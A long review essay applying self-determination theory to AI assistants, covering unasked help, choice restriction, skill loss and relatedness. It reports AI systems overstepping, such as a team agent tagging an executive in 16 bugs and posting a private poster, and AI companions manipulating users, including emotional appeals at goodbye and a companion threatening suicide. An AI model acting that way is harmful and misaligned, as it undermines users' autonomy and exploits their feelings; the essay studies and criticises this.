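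The two versions differed in more than who spoke first. When CoCreator made contact, it began by saying that the participant was taking more time than usual, which was a criticism and a sign that it had been watching. It also told them that they would not be able to review its code. In the other version, participants asked for help and gave up the review themselves. Because the unasked offer was also critical, watchful and restrictive, we can't tell how much of the difference in reactions came from its being unasked.

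The damage to people's confidence also explains less than the study's framing suggests. In an additional analysis, Diebel and colleagues found that unasked help lowered people's intention to use CoCreator by 1.64 points. After they accounted for the loss of confidence, the drop was still 1.41 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Thwarted autonomy is an obvious candidate, especially given the ban on reviewing the code, but the study didn't measure it.

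*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers, in which unasked help caused self-threat only when the assistant was more competent than the developer. Similarly, *The New Social Image* (2026) found that people generally felt more ownership of their work, and found it more meaningful, when the AI was less competent or less proactive. These findings fit the analyst's case, in which the rewrite may have bothered her more because it was good. AI developers therefore can't count on better output to solve the problem, since assistants will outperform more of their users as they improve.

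### Advice that leaves one option

An assistant can also intrude by limiting what the user can do. *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making* (de Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede, 2021) tested the three needs with a chatbot that helped people make decisions. Some participants always saw the AI's support, while others chose whether to reveal it for each decision. Those who always saw it felt less autonomous but made better decisions.

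*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people who had to switch the AI on may have made worse decisions because they had less information. The AI was mostly right, and they probably used it less. This would have made their decisions worse however they felt about their autonomy, so the result isn't necessarily evidence that autonomy gets in the way of good decisions.

Faas and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second videos. Near the end of each, the drone met a problem such as strong wind or a low battery, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action such as flying higher or landing. Everyone saw six actions, but depending on the group, an AI had greyed out none, two, four or five of them. In the first nine scenarios, the action that would save the drone could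 always still be selected.

People with one selectable action saved the drone more often than the other groups and decided faster. This was almost inevitable, because they could fail only by not pressing the button in time. But they felt less autonomous than every other group, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions. The number of actions made no significant difference to how much people enjoyed the task.

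The gaps between people with and without a choice grew during the session. After the first scenario, people with a choice rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on a 7-point scale. After the ninth, they rated it 0.6 to 0.9 points higher. The gap in meaningfulness grew from almost nothing to between 0.5 and 0.7 points. The autonomy gap didn't grow smoothly, and not every comparison was significant, but people without a choice started to doubt that their work mattered after only about ten minutes of using the system.

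Having two actions was enough to avoid most of this. People with two, four or six actions didn't differ significantly in how autonomous they felt. Faas and colleagues see this as fairly good news for safety-critical work, since it suggests an AI could remove the worst options without making people feel controlled. They also warn that a company could exploit the effect by giving people choices that make no practical difference.

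The improvement in accuracy depends entirely on the AI never being wrong. If it had greyed out the right action, people with only one button could not have saved the drone. In the other three groups, each extra point of perceived autonomy went with about five percentage points more correct decisions. Participants learned after every scenario whether the drone had survived, so doing well may have made them feel in charge. It's just as likely that autonomy helped them perform, which would be a better reason to care about it.

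### An agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied people who, unlike these participants, had an assistant in their own work. Over five months, a large technology company gave more than 20 of its teams a proactive assistant called Team Agent. It had its own account, read the team's chats and documents, and could file bugs, schedule meetings, create documents and message people without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, choosing some who liked it and some who didn't. One user called it a "lifesaver", while another had learned to ignore it.

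Users welcomed several things Team Agent did unasked. When two people were taking over a channel with 1,500 members, it nudged them to continue in a side thread. It suggested replacing one long exchange of messages with a meeting. It privately messaged someone whose work had drifted from the team's plan, and they appreciated it. It also found a bug in a way that one engineer thought no human would have tried.

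They resented others:

- It left a host of comments on documents to report contradictions that were really just older versions. The notifications took many developers away from their work for part of the next morning.
- It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs.
- It posted a link to a poster that its owner had said was going well but didn't want anyone to see yet.
- It took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately told the person who had made it to watch their tone.
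- It interrupted lively discussions to suggest that the people involved should meet to resolve their disagreement.

Most of the welcome interventions depended on things a program can detect, such as the number of messages in a channel or a mismatch between someone's work and a written plan. The unwelcome ones depended on things nobody had written down, such as which document was out of date or whether an argument was friendly. Qadri and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. The meeting suggestion was helpful when the conversation had got stuck and annoying when it hadn't, which makes it hard to sort interventions into good and bad types.

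The meeting suggestions may also help explain why offers did no better than drafts in Harari and Amir's experiment. One participant pointed out that when the agent proposes a meeting between two colleagues, one of them has to turn the other down, though neither had wanted to meet. An offer leaves the decision with the user, but she then has to make it, which is sometimes awkward.

The monitoring itself bothered some participants. One compared the agent to Big Brother, and another felt they had to be positive all the time in case it complained. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to private chats it couldn't read. SDT researchers would expect something like this from the experiments on surveillance, although people also had practical reasons to keep hiring discussions private.

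These are the recollections of 17 people at a company where experimenting with AI is normal, and four of them had used the agent for only a week. Some of the paper's authors built the agent, but a separate group of researchers ran and analysed the interviews. The interviews are good evidence of what can annoy or please people, but not of how often it happens.

### Sixteen writers and 1,100 suggestions

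The other field study is closer to the analyst's situation. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a software company used a text editor for their own writing for a week. They first set up "partners", each with a role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and a description of when its help would be useful. When a writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some text, the software checked whether a partner's conditions were met. If they seemed to be, a small tag with the partner's name appeared in the margin. The writer could click on the tag to read a suggestion, phrased as a question, and could then ask the partner to write or revise the text. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded after 15 seconds.

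Over 66 sessions, the partners stepped in 1,100 times, about once a minute. Writers ignored 58% of the tags, opened another 20% only to read the suggestion, and went on to request text or edits in the remaining 22%. They kept 84% of the resulting text. Although they ignored most of the tags, they rated the support 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness. An assistant that interrupted just as often with a box they had to close would presumably have done much worse.

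Writers were most likely to ignore a tag that appeared after a pause (64%) and least likely to ignore one that appeared when they had selected some text (35%). A writer may stop typing because she is stuck or because she is thinking hard, and software can't tell which from the keyboard alone, though designers often treat a pause as a good moment to interrupt. Selecting text, by contrast, is already close to a request. The writers judged timing by whether the suggestion matched what they were trying to do at that moment. They also noticed when the software failed to step in, and one was annoyed that a partner had stayed silent when it would have been useful. An assistant that always kept quiet when in doubt would therefore sometimes withhold help that writers wanted.

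A small experiment suggests that a robot's warm tone may not make up for badly timed interruptions. Seo (2026), in *The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation*, had 20 pairs of students brainstorm with a robot that was either warm and encouraging or blunt and pushy. The students reported slightly more frustration of their need for autonomy with the warm robot (2.43 against 2.03 on a 5-point scale), apparently because it kept talking when they had gone quiet to think. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result. It comes from a bachelor's thesis, is borderline (*p* = .050), and looks more certain than it is because the analysis treats the two members of each pair as independent.

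### Consent given in advance

The writers welcomed unasked help more than the people in the vignette experiments did, perhaps partly because they all already used AI for writing and had volunteered for the study. They had also decided beforehand what kind of help they wanted and roughly when, whereas Harari and Amir's participants had not set up the pop-up. The writers didn't ask for any particular suggestion, but each one came from a partner they had switched on. It is harder to take a counterargument as a slight on your ability if you set up a partner to provide counterarguments.

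If that's right, consenting to a kind of help may matter more than confirming each instance of it. Harari and Amir suggest a similar design, in which users set how much initiative an assistant may take for different tasks. The interviews about Team Agent offer some support. People who felt they had chosen to experiment with the agent were patient with its mistakes, while one who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked nearly everything it did unasked. But formal consent wasn't enough. Every team member had signed an agreement before the agent arrived, and it could privately message only people on an approved list, yet one participant couldn't remember anyone agreeing to be messaged.

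Several participants thought that an agent should earn its freedom gradually, as a new colleague does. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one complained. Some teams did begin with small, low-risk tasks. But Team Agent could be excellent at debugging and still get the social norms wrong, so its success at one task was weak evidence that it would do well at another. An agent would have to earn trust separately for each kind of task, and users would need to be able to withdraw that trust. The software made this hard. One participant told the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but they had no way to find out whether anything had changed. When the agent made a chain of mistaken edits in a shared document, people had no easy way to reverse them.

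How an assistant helps seems to matter as much as whether the user consented. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study liked the tags because they were small, stayed out of the text and disappeared on their own. They mostly preferred questions to instructions because questions left the decision to them, although one objected that a question is no use to someone who doesn't know enough to answer it. They were reluctant to let the software write for them, for example by replying to a counterargument, when it was meant to make them think.

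The form of the help might even determine whether people get used to an assistant or grow tired of it. The drone supervisors with a single button felt less autonomous as the session went on, while the writers, who could ignore everything the assistant offered, became more satisfied from one session to the next. The two studies differ in too many ways for this to be more than a guess. The vignette experiments can't test it because they captured only first impressions. Their participants never found out whether the draft was any good, and a user who had seen ten good drafts might feel either less threatened or more threatened by the eleventh.

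An experiment that gave people the same working assistant for several weeks and randomly varied who decides when it may step in would settle most of this, but nobody has run one yet. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, and they told their writers to keep confidential work out of the editor, so the study probably missed the writing that mattered most to those writers. For now, there is some support for the analyst's assistant checking her totals freely if she has agreed to that, and for marking a weak paragraph in the margin without changing it, but none for rewriting the report while she is at lunch.

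## When does successful help leave the user less capable?

Most of the experiments on unasked help measured how people felt about an assistant, not what they could do once it was gone. In SDT, competence includes both feeling effective and developing one's abilities. An assistant can make someone feel effective while giving her less chance to develop her abilities, so a designer who wants to support competence has to decide which to aim for.

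### Four things called competence

*Advancing Self-Determination Theory via Computational Modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the theory's main books from 1985 to 2017 and finds that "competence" covers several experiences that need not occur together. The published article lists three. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version of the list with a fourth, skill use, which is worth keeping for assistants.

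Suppose a computing student has to write a program that matches people on a waiting list with available hostel beds. She describes the problem in one sentence, and an assistant writes the whole program, which passes every test. The last column of the table is a guess at how this would affect a typical student.

| Facet of competence | What the person notices | When the assistant writes the program |
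|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Her actions have effects, intended or not | Probably rises, since one sentence produced a working program |
| Skill use | She has a chance to use a skill, or is using one | Falls for programming, and may rise a little for describing problems |
| Task performance | She is doing well at something she set out to do | Rises, if she thinks of the program as her work |
| Capacity growth | Her skills are getting stronger or wider | Falls, unless she studies the code |

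So there is no single answer to whether the assistant has met her need for competence. Her answers to the usual questionnaires would probably indicate that it has, because most of the statements are about task performance, such as "I feel capable at what I do." In the three general questionnaires that Deterding and colleagues examined, only one statement is about learning new skills. They still consider the questionnaires useful, since the scores predict many outcomes well. But a company could give one to a class of these students and record a rise in competence while the students learned very little.

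By contrast, players of very difficult video games report that they can feel themselves improving even as they lose repeatedly, and that they find the improvement motivating.

### Why "optimal challenge" is hard to build

SDT's standard advice for supporting competence is to give people an optimal challenge, neither too easy nor too hard. An assistant might try to do this by taking over whatever is too hard for the user and leaving her the rest. Deterding and colleagues think that a skilled tutor can follow the advice well enough by watching for boredom or frustration and changing the task, but that software would need a much more precise definition of optimal challenge.

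The theory's texts differ on how hard an optimal challenge is. In 1985, Deci and Ryan wrote that intrinsically motivated people prefer tasks at which they have a less than even chance of success. In 2017, they wrote that people should succeed at the vast majority of tasks, with something harder now and then. A developer would need to know how often to set harder tasks, and whether to measure difficulty by the user's success rate or by comparing her skill with the task, as chess ratings do. A 2015 meta-analysis found that studies had measured challenge in too many ways for their results to be combined.

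The vagueness also makes the claim hard to refute. A large experiment on difficulty in games by Deterding and a colleague seemed to contradict the theory, but a defender could always reply that none of the difficulty levels tested was optimal.

One difficulty is that different facets of competence require different challenges. Deterding and colleagues show this with a toy model. Let *s*(*t*) be how well someone does on attempt *t*, from 0 to 1, and *C*(*t*) be how much that attempt satisfies their need for competence. If competence is task performance, then *C*(*t*) = *s*(*t*). If it is capacity growth, then *C*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − 1), the improvement since the last attempt.

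Say the student scores 0.90 and then 0.91 on an easy exercise, and 0.20 and then 0.35 on a hard one. The easy exercise is much more satisfying by the performance formula (0.91 against 0.35), but the hard one is much more satisfying by the growth formula (0.15 against 0.01). An assistant built to maximise performance would always steer her to the easiest exercise, or do the hard ones for her. An assistant built to maximise growth would give her the hardest thing she could still learn, and move her on as soon as her progress slowed.

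Neither formula fits all the evidence. People report feeling more competent the easier a task is, yet they often choose very hard tasks and stick with them. In one study of how people chose between tasks in an online game, the best-fitting model combined performance, growth and the reduction of uncertainty. Both facets probably matter, but nobody has worked out how much each matters in writing reports or code.

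### Good decisions without learning

If help can improve people's work without teaching them, experiments need to test people again after the help stops. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues did this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). They had 628 people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a series of invented characters. Everyone judged five characters alone, then 14 more, then another five alone. For the middle 14, most saw suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time.

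The groups differed in how the AI explained its choices. One group saw ordinary explanations, which listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Another saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the one most people would probably make. For a retired woman who wanted more muscle and flexibility, for example, the AI said that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. A third group made their own choice first and then saw the AI's case against it.

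| Group | Correct during the middle 14 | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57% | 43% |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions by about the same amount, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one. But people who had seen the AI's choice contrasted with a likely human choice did better alone than people who had seen ordinary explanations (*d* = 0.35). Ordinary explanations produced no significant learning compared with no AI. In a fifth group, the AI compared its choice with a randomly picked exercise, and people scored 41% alone, so it's less clear how much it matters that the AI predicts the user's actual mistake.

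Among people who had AI help, how competent they felt was uncorrelated with how much they learned. The group given ordinary explanations felt as competent as the group that learned most. People whose choices the AI had criticised felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast in advance, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they learned.

People given ordinary explanations in this experiment missed a chance to learn, which is a smaller harm than losing skill, and the experiment doesn't show that help made anyone worse. It tested people on a single task, only minutes later. The contrastive explanations didn't protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

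### Programmers learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who had to learn something to do their task. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

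The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.74, *p* = .010). Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing it questions. It did help people finish. Four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second program, and nobody with AI did.

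The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug. They also correctly thought they had learned more.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
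| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the better scores. It does suggest that learning depends on more than how much code the AI writes. The two best scorers let the AI write their code, and until they started asking questions, they looked much like the people who learned little. An assistant couldn't have distinguished them from those people by counting accepted lines of code.

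The assistant in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, and people had to work out what to ask it. Coding agents now need much less from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because writing the questions was a way of thinking about the problem.

Other trials give mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students maths practice. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48%, but they later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had never had the tutor. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam.
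- Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone.
- Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise writing with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts. Their skill improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures.

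Fan thinks these results depend on who does the thinking. That seems likely, but nobody has tested it directly. The trials randomly assigned people to a tool or a version of a tool, but people then decided how hard to think, so keen students may both ask for explanations and learn more. Holding back answers isn't always better, either. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect, apparently because novices often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

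### Interest in the next task

A user who can still do a task may no longer want to. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people in total. Participants did common work tasks, such as writing a post or an email, with or without generative AI, and some switched from working with AI to working alone. After each task, they rated their motivation, boredom and sense of control.

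According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), AI help improved people's first piece of work, but when they did the next task alone, they did no better and sometimes slightly worse. After this switch to working alone, they felt more in control, but also less interested and more bored.

Motivation and the sense of control moved in opposite directions, which is a slight problem for SDT. The theory's defenders could reply that feeling in control isn't the same as acting willingly. Another explanation is that writing an email by hand feels slow after watching an AI do it, in which case the boredom might wear off. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

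AI may also increase motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer*, an article about university students, cites experiments in which AI-assisted teaching motivated students more than conventional teaching did. These findings are compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, because a lesson with AI might be more interesting and still make the next unassisted task feel duller. If so, helping only some of the time could itself reduce motivation. An assistant that writes the analyst's emails on Monday but not on Tuesday may make Tuesday's emails feel duller to write than if it had never helped.

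### What users report about dependence

Three studies from 2026 used SDT to interpret people's own reports of how relying on AI had affected them. None tested whether anyone had lost a skill.

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project in which their teachers encouraged them to use AI. In surveys and focus groups, some students said they had let the AI make design decisions, ended up with a program they couldn't understand, and then needed the AI even more because nobody on the team could fix it. They felt ashamed and disconnected from the work. Others kept or regained their judgment by having the AI work in small steps they could test, editing its plans before it wrote any code, and asking it to explain its code. Relaxed deadlines and a class on working with AI seemed to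 help.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (74) considered themselves dependent. Some described handing over their learning and decisions to chatbots and feeling their abilities fade. One programmer said their coding skills had begun to atrophy as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. The dependent group also agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, so wanting to improve doesn't guarantee using AI in a way that helps.

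In *You Don't Have To Use What The AI Suggests* (2026), Frenzel-Piasentin, Finze and Kosok report similar worries from focus groups of knowledge workers. The workers said AI could help them learn and get more done, but it could also mean that how well they performed no longer matched how much they felt they had mastered.

Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that people can feel competent without having learned, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the help has not harmed their abilities. A user's complaint that she is losing a skill may be more reliable, because she has probably tried to do something and found it harder than it used to be. Fixed survey questions can miss these problems. Cassee and colleagues could see that the students had surrendered their judgment only from their open answers and discussions, and Milton and colleagues' dependent participants mostly disagreed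 with the statements on existing dependence scales.

### Giving up a skill on purpose

Many people are glad to have lost a skill. Few people with a calculator miss long division, and the analyst may feel the same about formatting references. If she doesn't value the skill, an assistant probably has little reason to preserve it for her.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, accept much of this. They think a programmer who loses some ability to write code alone may have lost nothing important if she now produces better code with AI. This is consistent with SDT, because people can meet their need for competence without any particular skill. Someone who leaves formatting to an AI can feel effective and keep developing in other ways. The theory would predict harm only if she gave up so much that little was left for her to be good at.

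The reply is weaker when she needs the skill to judge the assistant's work. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about losing judgment than about losing the ability to code, partly because AI systems rarely signal when they are failing. They cite a study in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost most in debugging, which they would need to catch the AI's mistakes. This worry should shrink as assistants make fewer errors, at least for work with an independent check, such as code with thorough tests. It will probably shrink less for the analyst's commentary, because the assistant may not know what the trustees asked at their last meeting.

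It also matters whether the user chose to give up the skill, and using help repeatedly doesn't show that she did. The students in Cassee and colleagues' study don't seem to have decided to stop understanding their own programs. They had deadlines, unfamiliar tools and an assistant that could always do the next step. One of Milton and colleagues' participants admitted turning to chatbots too quickly while knowing it would probably be better to do the work themselves.

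So an assistant should give a lot of weight to what the user has said she wants from the task. If the analyst has said she wants to get better at writing commentary, that counts against rewriting her third section, even if the assistant's version would be better. The assistant could still help by borrowing Buçinca and colleagues' method. It could tell her that many people would attribute the fall in bed numbers to lower demand, but that her figures point to the repairs at Elm Street, and leave her to write the paragraph.

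Wanting to do a task is different from wanting to learn it. If the analyst simply enjoys working out what the figures mean, she wants to use a skill she already has, and even a good hint could spoil the task, as it would a crossword. An assistant told only that she "cared about competence" would probably miss this difference.

If a user asks the assistant to label her 300 expense lines because she is sick of labelling, her need for competence isn't a good reason to refuse. Refusing would thwart her autonomy for the sake of a skill she has no use for. But the assistant should take the request to cover only the labelling, because she may still want to decide for herself what the expenses show. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that leaving people passive in the early, creative part of a job can reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of their work, perhaps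 especially for stronger writers.

Often the user won't have said whether she wants to do a task herself, and the assistant can't tell much from her clicks. It could ask her once, when she starts a new kind of task, and let her change her answer when a deadline is close.

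## What does the need for relatedness ask of an assistant?

Unlike autonomy and competence, relatedness always involves someone else, and designers disagree about whether the assistant can be that someone. Some want the assistant to meet the need by being good company, while others want it to protect the user's ties to other people. These aims can conflict. A companion app that keeps the analyst chatting all evening may make her feel less lonely but also stop her from ringing her sister.

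### Caring and being cared for

Janssen and Schadenberg (2024) argue in *A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being* that social robots could be an important source of need satisfaction, because people can come to see a robot that acts on its own and responds socially as a partner in a relationship. They also warn that a robot can support someone's needs while she is using it but thwart them in the rest of her life.

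Their definition of relatedness, like Deci and Ryan's, includes caring for others as well as receiving care, which makes it hard to apply to chatbots. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) conclude from research on close relationships that chatbots can make people feel understood, but that users can do very little for a chatbot in return because it has no tangible needs. People who support other people benefit from doing so, and may even live longer. A chatbot also hasn't chosen its user. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people spent 20 minutes talking to someone face to face, to someone online or to the companion chatbot Replika. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but people liked the human partners more.

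SDT's mini-theory of close relationships, relationships motivation theory, gives another reason for doubt. According to Mackenzie's summary, *Relationships Motivation Theory*, relatedness suffers if either person seems not to be in the relationship willingly. Someone who knows that an app is friendly to every subscriber has little reason to think it chooses to be friendly.

An assistant may still be able to satisfy the need for relatedness, because SDT researchers measure need satisfaction by asking people about their experience. A user may feel cared for, or feel that she is looking after her chatbot, whether or not she is right. Some questionnaires even measure how close people feel to a technology. So it matters what people feel when they know they are talking to an AI, and how they fare afterwards.

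### One tutor, two labels

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, tested whether labeling a tutor as human or AI makes a difference by itself. They gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions each, of about half an hour, by text chat. The sessions taught students to explain in plain English what pieces of Python code do. The researchers told the students that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same person tutored both sessions and followed the same guidelines.

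The students' median rating for competence was the same with both tutors (10 out of 12). For relatedness, it was 19 out of 24 with the "human" and 16 with the "AI" (*p* = .038). That difference isn't significant after correcting for the study's four comparisons, which lowers the threshold to .0125. The interviews are consistent with a difference, though. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, and much of the gap in the ratings came from the statements "The tutor cares about me" and "I really liked the tutor". Better wording probably wouldn't have convinced them, because the "AI" was already a person.

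The study may understate the difference, because several students thought the supposed human sounded like an AI, and Vu and colleagues didn't check whether people believed the labels. But five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor, and one of them didn't want to overwhelm the tutor with questions.

### Feeling understood

In other experiments, the reply mattered more than who sent it. Psychologists call the sense that someone understands, values and cares about you "perceived responsiveness", and many think it is how personal conversations bring people closer. *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (2026) found that it also drives people's sense of connection with chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, deeper topics helped only indirectly, because people who disclosed more gave the chatbot more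 to respond to. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they thought it was human.

These results only partly agree with the tutoring study, and further research is just as divided. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI had an advantage only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the finding stated in its title. Perhaps how comforted people feel depends on the words of a reply, while whether they think anyone cares about them depends on what they believe about the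 sender. If so, a chatbot could be good at the comforting part of relatedness but bad at making people feel cared about.

People who seek emotional support from language models often value not having to give anything in return. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, used SDT's three needs to interpret Reddit discussions. Users liked that the models were always available, didn't judge them and spared them from burdening anyone. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man whose father had died said he opened up more to ChatGPT because he didn't feel like a burden. That may well have helped him. But friends who burden each other also get the chance to look after each other, and caring for others is part of relatedness. A chatbot is easy to confide in partly because users don't have to care for it in return.

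### An unpopular teammate

An assistant can also serve relatedness by improving how people get on with one another. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) added an AI teammate called Alex Ivy to the group chats of 17 student teams for five weekly sessions. The analysis included 48 students. The software determined when to step in. In nine teams, it challenged quick agreement and raised other points of view. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out contributions the group had overlooked, but it was instructed not to propose solutions.

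Students rated this supportive version much less helpful in every session (*g* = 1.57, read much like *d*). Some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams with the supportive version started below the others and finished above them when students rated how well their team combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreement (*g* = 1.30, *p* = .015).

The teams that rated the supportive agent least helpful improved the most (*r* = .64). The agent may have brought them together without getting the credit, but they may instead have bonded over putting up with it, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge. The study is small, lost a session to a technical fault and measured teamwork instead of relatedness. Still, it is a reason not to judge an assistant's effect on a group by how much people like the assistant. Students found the agent more helpful in sessions where it wrote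 more, so a developer who pursued good ratings might build an assistant that dominates the conversation between the people it is supposed to connect.

### Warmth with conditions

The need for relatedness can also make an assistant harder to override if the assistant's warmth depends on what the user does. SDT researchers have studied such conditional regard mostly in parents. *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (Assor, Roth and Deci, 2004) found that it was associated with children doing what their parents wanted, but also with resentment and unstable self-esteem. Roth, Assor and colleagues (2009) describe the children in these results as complying out of an inner compulsion, which is a sign of introjection. The evidence is people's reports about their own parents, so it can't establish that the parents' behaviour caused the harm.

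An assistant could put similar pressure on the analyst without threatening her. Suppose it thanks her cheerfully whenever she keeps an edit and turns curt when she presses undo. To keep things pleasant, she may start accepting edits she doesn't want, and someone reading the log would get the impression that she likes its work more and more.

Saying goodbye is an override too, because it stops the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user there, from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

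They then had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and say goodbye. They randomly varied Jessie's reply, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes them a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
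| Pretends to grab them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protests that they are leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pleads that it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the plain goodbye, though the largest difference was only about 80 seconds. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every appeal. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving.

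Guilt didn't explain the effect either, and the pleading reply, which seems the most likely to cause guilt, worked least well. This is some evidence against conditional regard as the explanation, although people may not feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had been talking to for only 15 minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The pleading and arm-grabbing replies raised the average from 46 out of 100 to 70 and 74, but the hint didn't raise it. Since the hint also works best, companies have little commercial reason to give it up.

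Guilt may matter more in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another's threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. General-purpose assistants can make similar appeals. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. Users like these get to care for someone, in a sense, but the need they are trying to meet is made up. The interviews don't measure how common such experiences are.

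### Company for people who have none

Someone who has nobody to call has less to lose from an AI's company. Smith and colleagues report an experiment in which 15 minutes with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as chatting online with a person, and more than watching videos. In a follow-up, people felt less lonely after each daily session for a week, although the drop was largest on the first day. In a survey of 101 Replika users, people reported feeling closer to Replika than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member.

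Users can benefit from attachment to a chatbot without deceiving themselves about what it is. For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. The interviewees formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities, and saw it as a complement to their human relationships.

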